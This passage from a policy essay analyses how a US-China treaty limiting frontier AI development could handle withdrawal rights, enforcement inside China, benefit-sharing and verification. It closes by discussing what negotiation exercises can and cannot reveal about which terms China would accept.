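The worked example from bargaining theory shows how a right to leave can persuade a reluctant country to join a treaty. Suppose China expects to learn next year whether the risk of catastrophe from racing is 20% or 40%, and thinks the two equally likely. Racing would be worth 0.32 to China if the risk is 20% and 0.24 if it is 40%, or 0.28 on average, so China would reject a permanent treaty worth 0.27. But if it could leave freely, it would stay if the risk proved to be 40% and leave to race if it proved to be 20%. That treaty would be worth 0.295 on average, so China would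 sign.

Allowing China to leave would reduce the treaty's expected value to the United States from 1.73 to about 1.5. The United States should still prefer this treaty to no treaty, because racing is worth only 1.12 to it on average.

Under the treaty Scher and colleagues drafted, a country would lose a great deal by leaving. The treaty has no end date. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it would first have to give up or disable its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. The draft defines advanced chips as those made at 28 nanometres or finer, which includes many chips for phones and cars. China would therefore have to dismantle much of the industry it has been building to escape American controls. After it left, other countries could still attack its data centres if they had credible evidence that it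 was developing superintelligence.

The aim is sensible, since a treaty against superintelligence would fail if a country could acquire chips as a member, then leave and keep them. But signing would be nearly irreversible for China, so its leaders would have to be very sure of either the danger or American good faith.

Finke would have the treaty end after five years. In that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the training limit. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier, after extraordinary events, by giving four months' notice. He chose four months because members might need to react to an outsider that was catching up, and the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build. If no outsider could catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

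A short notice period for withdrawal helps the country that can restart AI development fastest. If both countries kept their chips and the United States withdrew, China would have four months to prepare to race a country with about five times its compute. Beijing would take that possibility seriously, because the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and has left the Paris Agreement twice. A longer notice period would give China more time to buy or build chips, but China would also have to wait longer if it wanted to leave first.

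The treaty's end date raises a similar worry. Finke points out that companies confident a treaty will expire can spend its final years preparing to expand. American companies would probably have more resources to prepare with, so China might want the treaty to limit chip stockpiles as well as training. Such a limit would also restrict China's own efforts to catch up.

### Enforcement inside China

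A Narrow Path, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, would begin with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. The plan would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems and require licences for models above a certain size. National regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" would enforce the rules and could shut down training runs, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve companies.

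A critic who tested the plan against China's political economy thinks China is unlikely to have such a regulator. Chinese regulators answer to the state and the Party, and face pressure from local governments and well-connected companies. The critic imagines a regulator that follows the treaty at first, then overlooks a small omission in a report on a training run, then a weak safety test, until a laboratory is close to superintelligence. The critic cites two precedents: a failed attempt to set up independent regulation of the power industry in the early 2000s, and the aborted 2020 share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company.

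The Ant case supports the critic's point about independence, but it should also reassure a treaty partner a little. It shows that a regulator that cannot defy the leadership can still be very effective when the leadership wants a rule enforced. The authorities stopped what would have been the world's largest share sale two days before trading was due to begin.

Local officials may be harder to control. Their careers depend partly on growth and investment, so they have reason to protect a successful AI company from inspectors. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong provinces under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. The critic suspects the same could happen with AI in places such as Anhui, home of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and Guizhou, which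 has attracted cloud computing centres.

Companies could also cheat without official help. A laboratory might train several models below the licensing threshold, some on grey-market chips, and then merge them into a much stronger one. The critic expects little resistance from inside Chinese companies and cites the retailer Pinduoduo, whose internal oversight was too weak to stop its apps from exploiting flaws in Android phones to collect users' data. American companies have evaded rules too, so a treaty should not rely on internal committees in either country.

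The critic proposes remedies that fit the existing Chinese system. A treaty could require a competent regulator rather than an independent one and let outsiders check its work, as happens in China's civil nuclear industry. Central inspectors could bypass local governments. International staff could offer local officials training and equipment, which would also let the staff see what was going on. The Party committees inside technology companies could help enforce the rules if the leadership supported them.

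These changes would make a Chinese signature more valuable to other countries, but some would also make China less likely to sign. Nuclear inspections demand less of China than an AI treaty would, because China, as a nuclear-weapon state, chooses which civil plants to open to international inspectors. Inspections by China's central government look more promising, because Beijing has its own reasons to want honest reports from the provinces and has already shown that it can get them.

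The critic sees top leaders changing their minds as the greatest threat to the treaty. China has more reason to comply while it needs foreign chips and markets. Once it can make its own chips, it will lose less by breaking the treaty. The critic would therefore build rewards into the treaty from the start, including access to advanced chips with built-in controls, leading roles in international AI projects, and a share of the wealth from any safe and highly profitable AI system.

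### Sharing the benefits

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes a scenario in which China gets rewards of this kind. In early 2026, an American company working with the US government builds an AI system that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears that the Americans will use the system to race ahead to superintelligence, and threatens war unless they stop. To avoid a war that might become nuclear, the two governments agree that China can verify that American development is moving slowly.

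Most of the monitoring falls on the United States because most of the chips are there. With 80 units of compute in the United States and 15 in China, 84% of the monitored compute would be American even under a rule that treated every chip alike. China might also receive the previous generation of American models, or a direct share of American economic growth.

Scher and Thiergart present their 2024 scenario as plausible, but not as their main forecast. It is still useful because it reverses the usual roles, with China asking for the limit and the inspections and the United States having to open its data centres. But China gets these terms by threatening a war that would also devastate China, and an American president might decide that it was bluffing. Without the threat, it isn't clear why the United States would accept.

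The value of older American models to China would depend on how far behind it was. If it were seven months behind, its own companies might already have something about as good. If it were years behind, the previous generation of American models could be worth a great deal. Beijing would then depend on Washington to keep supplying them, much as it depends on foreign suppliers for the best chips today. A share of economic growth would be harder to cut off if a neutral fund held the money in advance, but it would do little for China's military position.

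In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a tougher bargain. An international agency would check each country's rules for frontier AI, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. The United States and its allies would train the most powerful models in a joint project, and agreements with adversaries would come last. This would offer China roughly what the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers countries without nuclear weapons, which is supervised access to the technology while others keep the most powerful version. China is a recognized nuclear-weapon state under that treaty, so the proposal would give it a lower status in AI than it has in nuclear weapons.

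Belfield's plan offers China a concrete reward for regulation it might want anyway. He notes that a draft Chinese AI law already based extra scrutiny on the amount of compute used in training. But the reward becomes less valuable as Chinese chips improve, and Beijing has been discouraging its companies from relying on American ones.

Opposition in Washington to offering China chips is also strong. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published an article arguing that the United States should reject any deal that eased chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, as it did in 2024. The article called a grand bargain to end the AI rivalry neither realistic nor desirable. It still took China's safety work seriously, citing the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks, whose results an Anthropic co-founder found similar to his own company's. If even Americans who take this research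 seriously reject the trade, negotiators may have to offer China other benefits, such as money, market access or relief from unrelated sanctions.

A gradual approach would put off the question of what China gets in return for accepting limits. Scher and colleagues sketch a path that begins with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Later, the United States and China would exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and warn each other before large training runs. They would agree to binding limits only after testing ways to verify them. Beijing likes no-first-use promises, and the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on resembles one of the early steps. These steps would require little of China, but they would also give it little reason to accept the later limits.

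### What role-play can show

Negotiation exercises offer an easy way to look for clauses that both sides could accept. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) turns position papers from a climate negotiation exercise, in which participants played different countries, into computer-readable games. In these games, countries make binding commitments one after another, so the order of the deals matters, as it would if China wanted chips before it accepted limits. The researchers treat the position papers as realistic material for a game, not as the policies of real states.

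The same caution applies to AI exercises in which people play China. Players can discover that two clauses conflict, or that a veto lets one team stop the treaty from working, but not how much Xi would give up for access to chips, because they or the organisers have to assume the answer. Americans playing China may just reproduce what Americans believe about it.

The rules of a simulation can also decide its outcome. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), which examines how language models behave in geopolitical simulations, includes a crisis between the United States, China and Taiwan. In the first round, the American side can choose to cut chip exports to China by 10%, by 50% or completely. These options are useful for studying escalation, but we would learn little about a treaty from them unless the players could also offer one.

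Talks with real Chinese participants avoid some of these problems. In October 2025, American and Chinese participants in a dialogue on the digital economy agreed on joint recommendations to their governments, which the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR) published as the *Consensus Agreement* (2025). The text covers AI and proposes more communication between the two governments. It shows what people from both countries could endorse, but they were not negotiating a cap and could not commit anyone to one.

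An exercise could better test which terms China would accept by giving former Chinese officials two versions of the same draft. One might offer China a veto but leave the chip controls in place, while the other offered it chips and a weaker vote. The former officials would not be speaking for Beijing, but they would probably know which version their old colleagues would refuse to send to the leadership.
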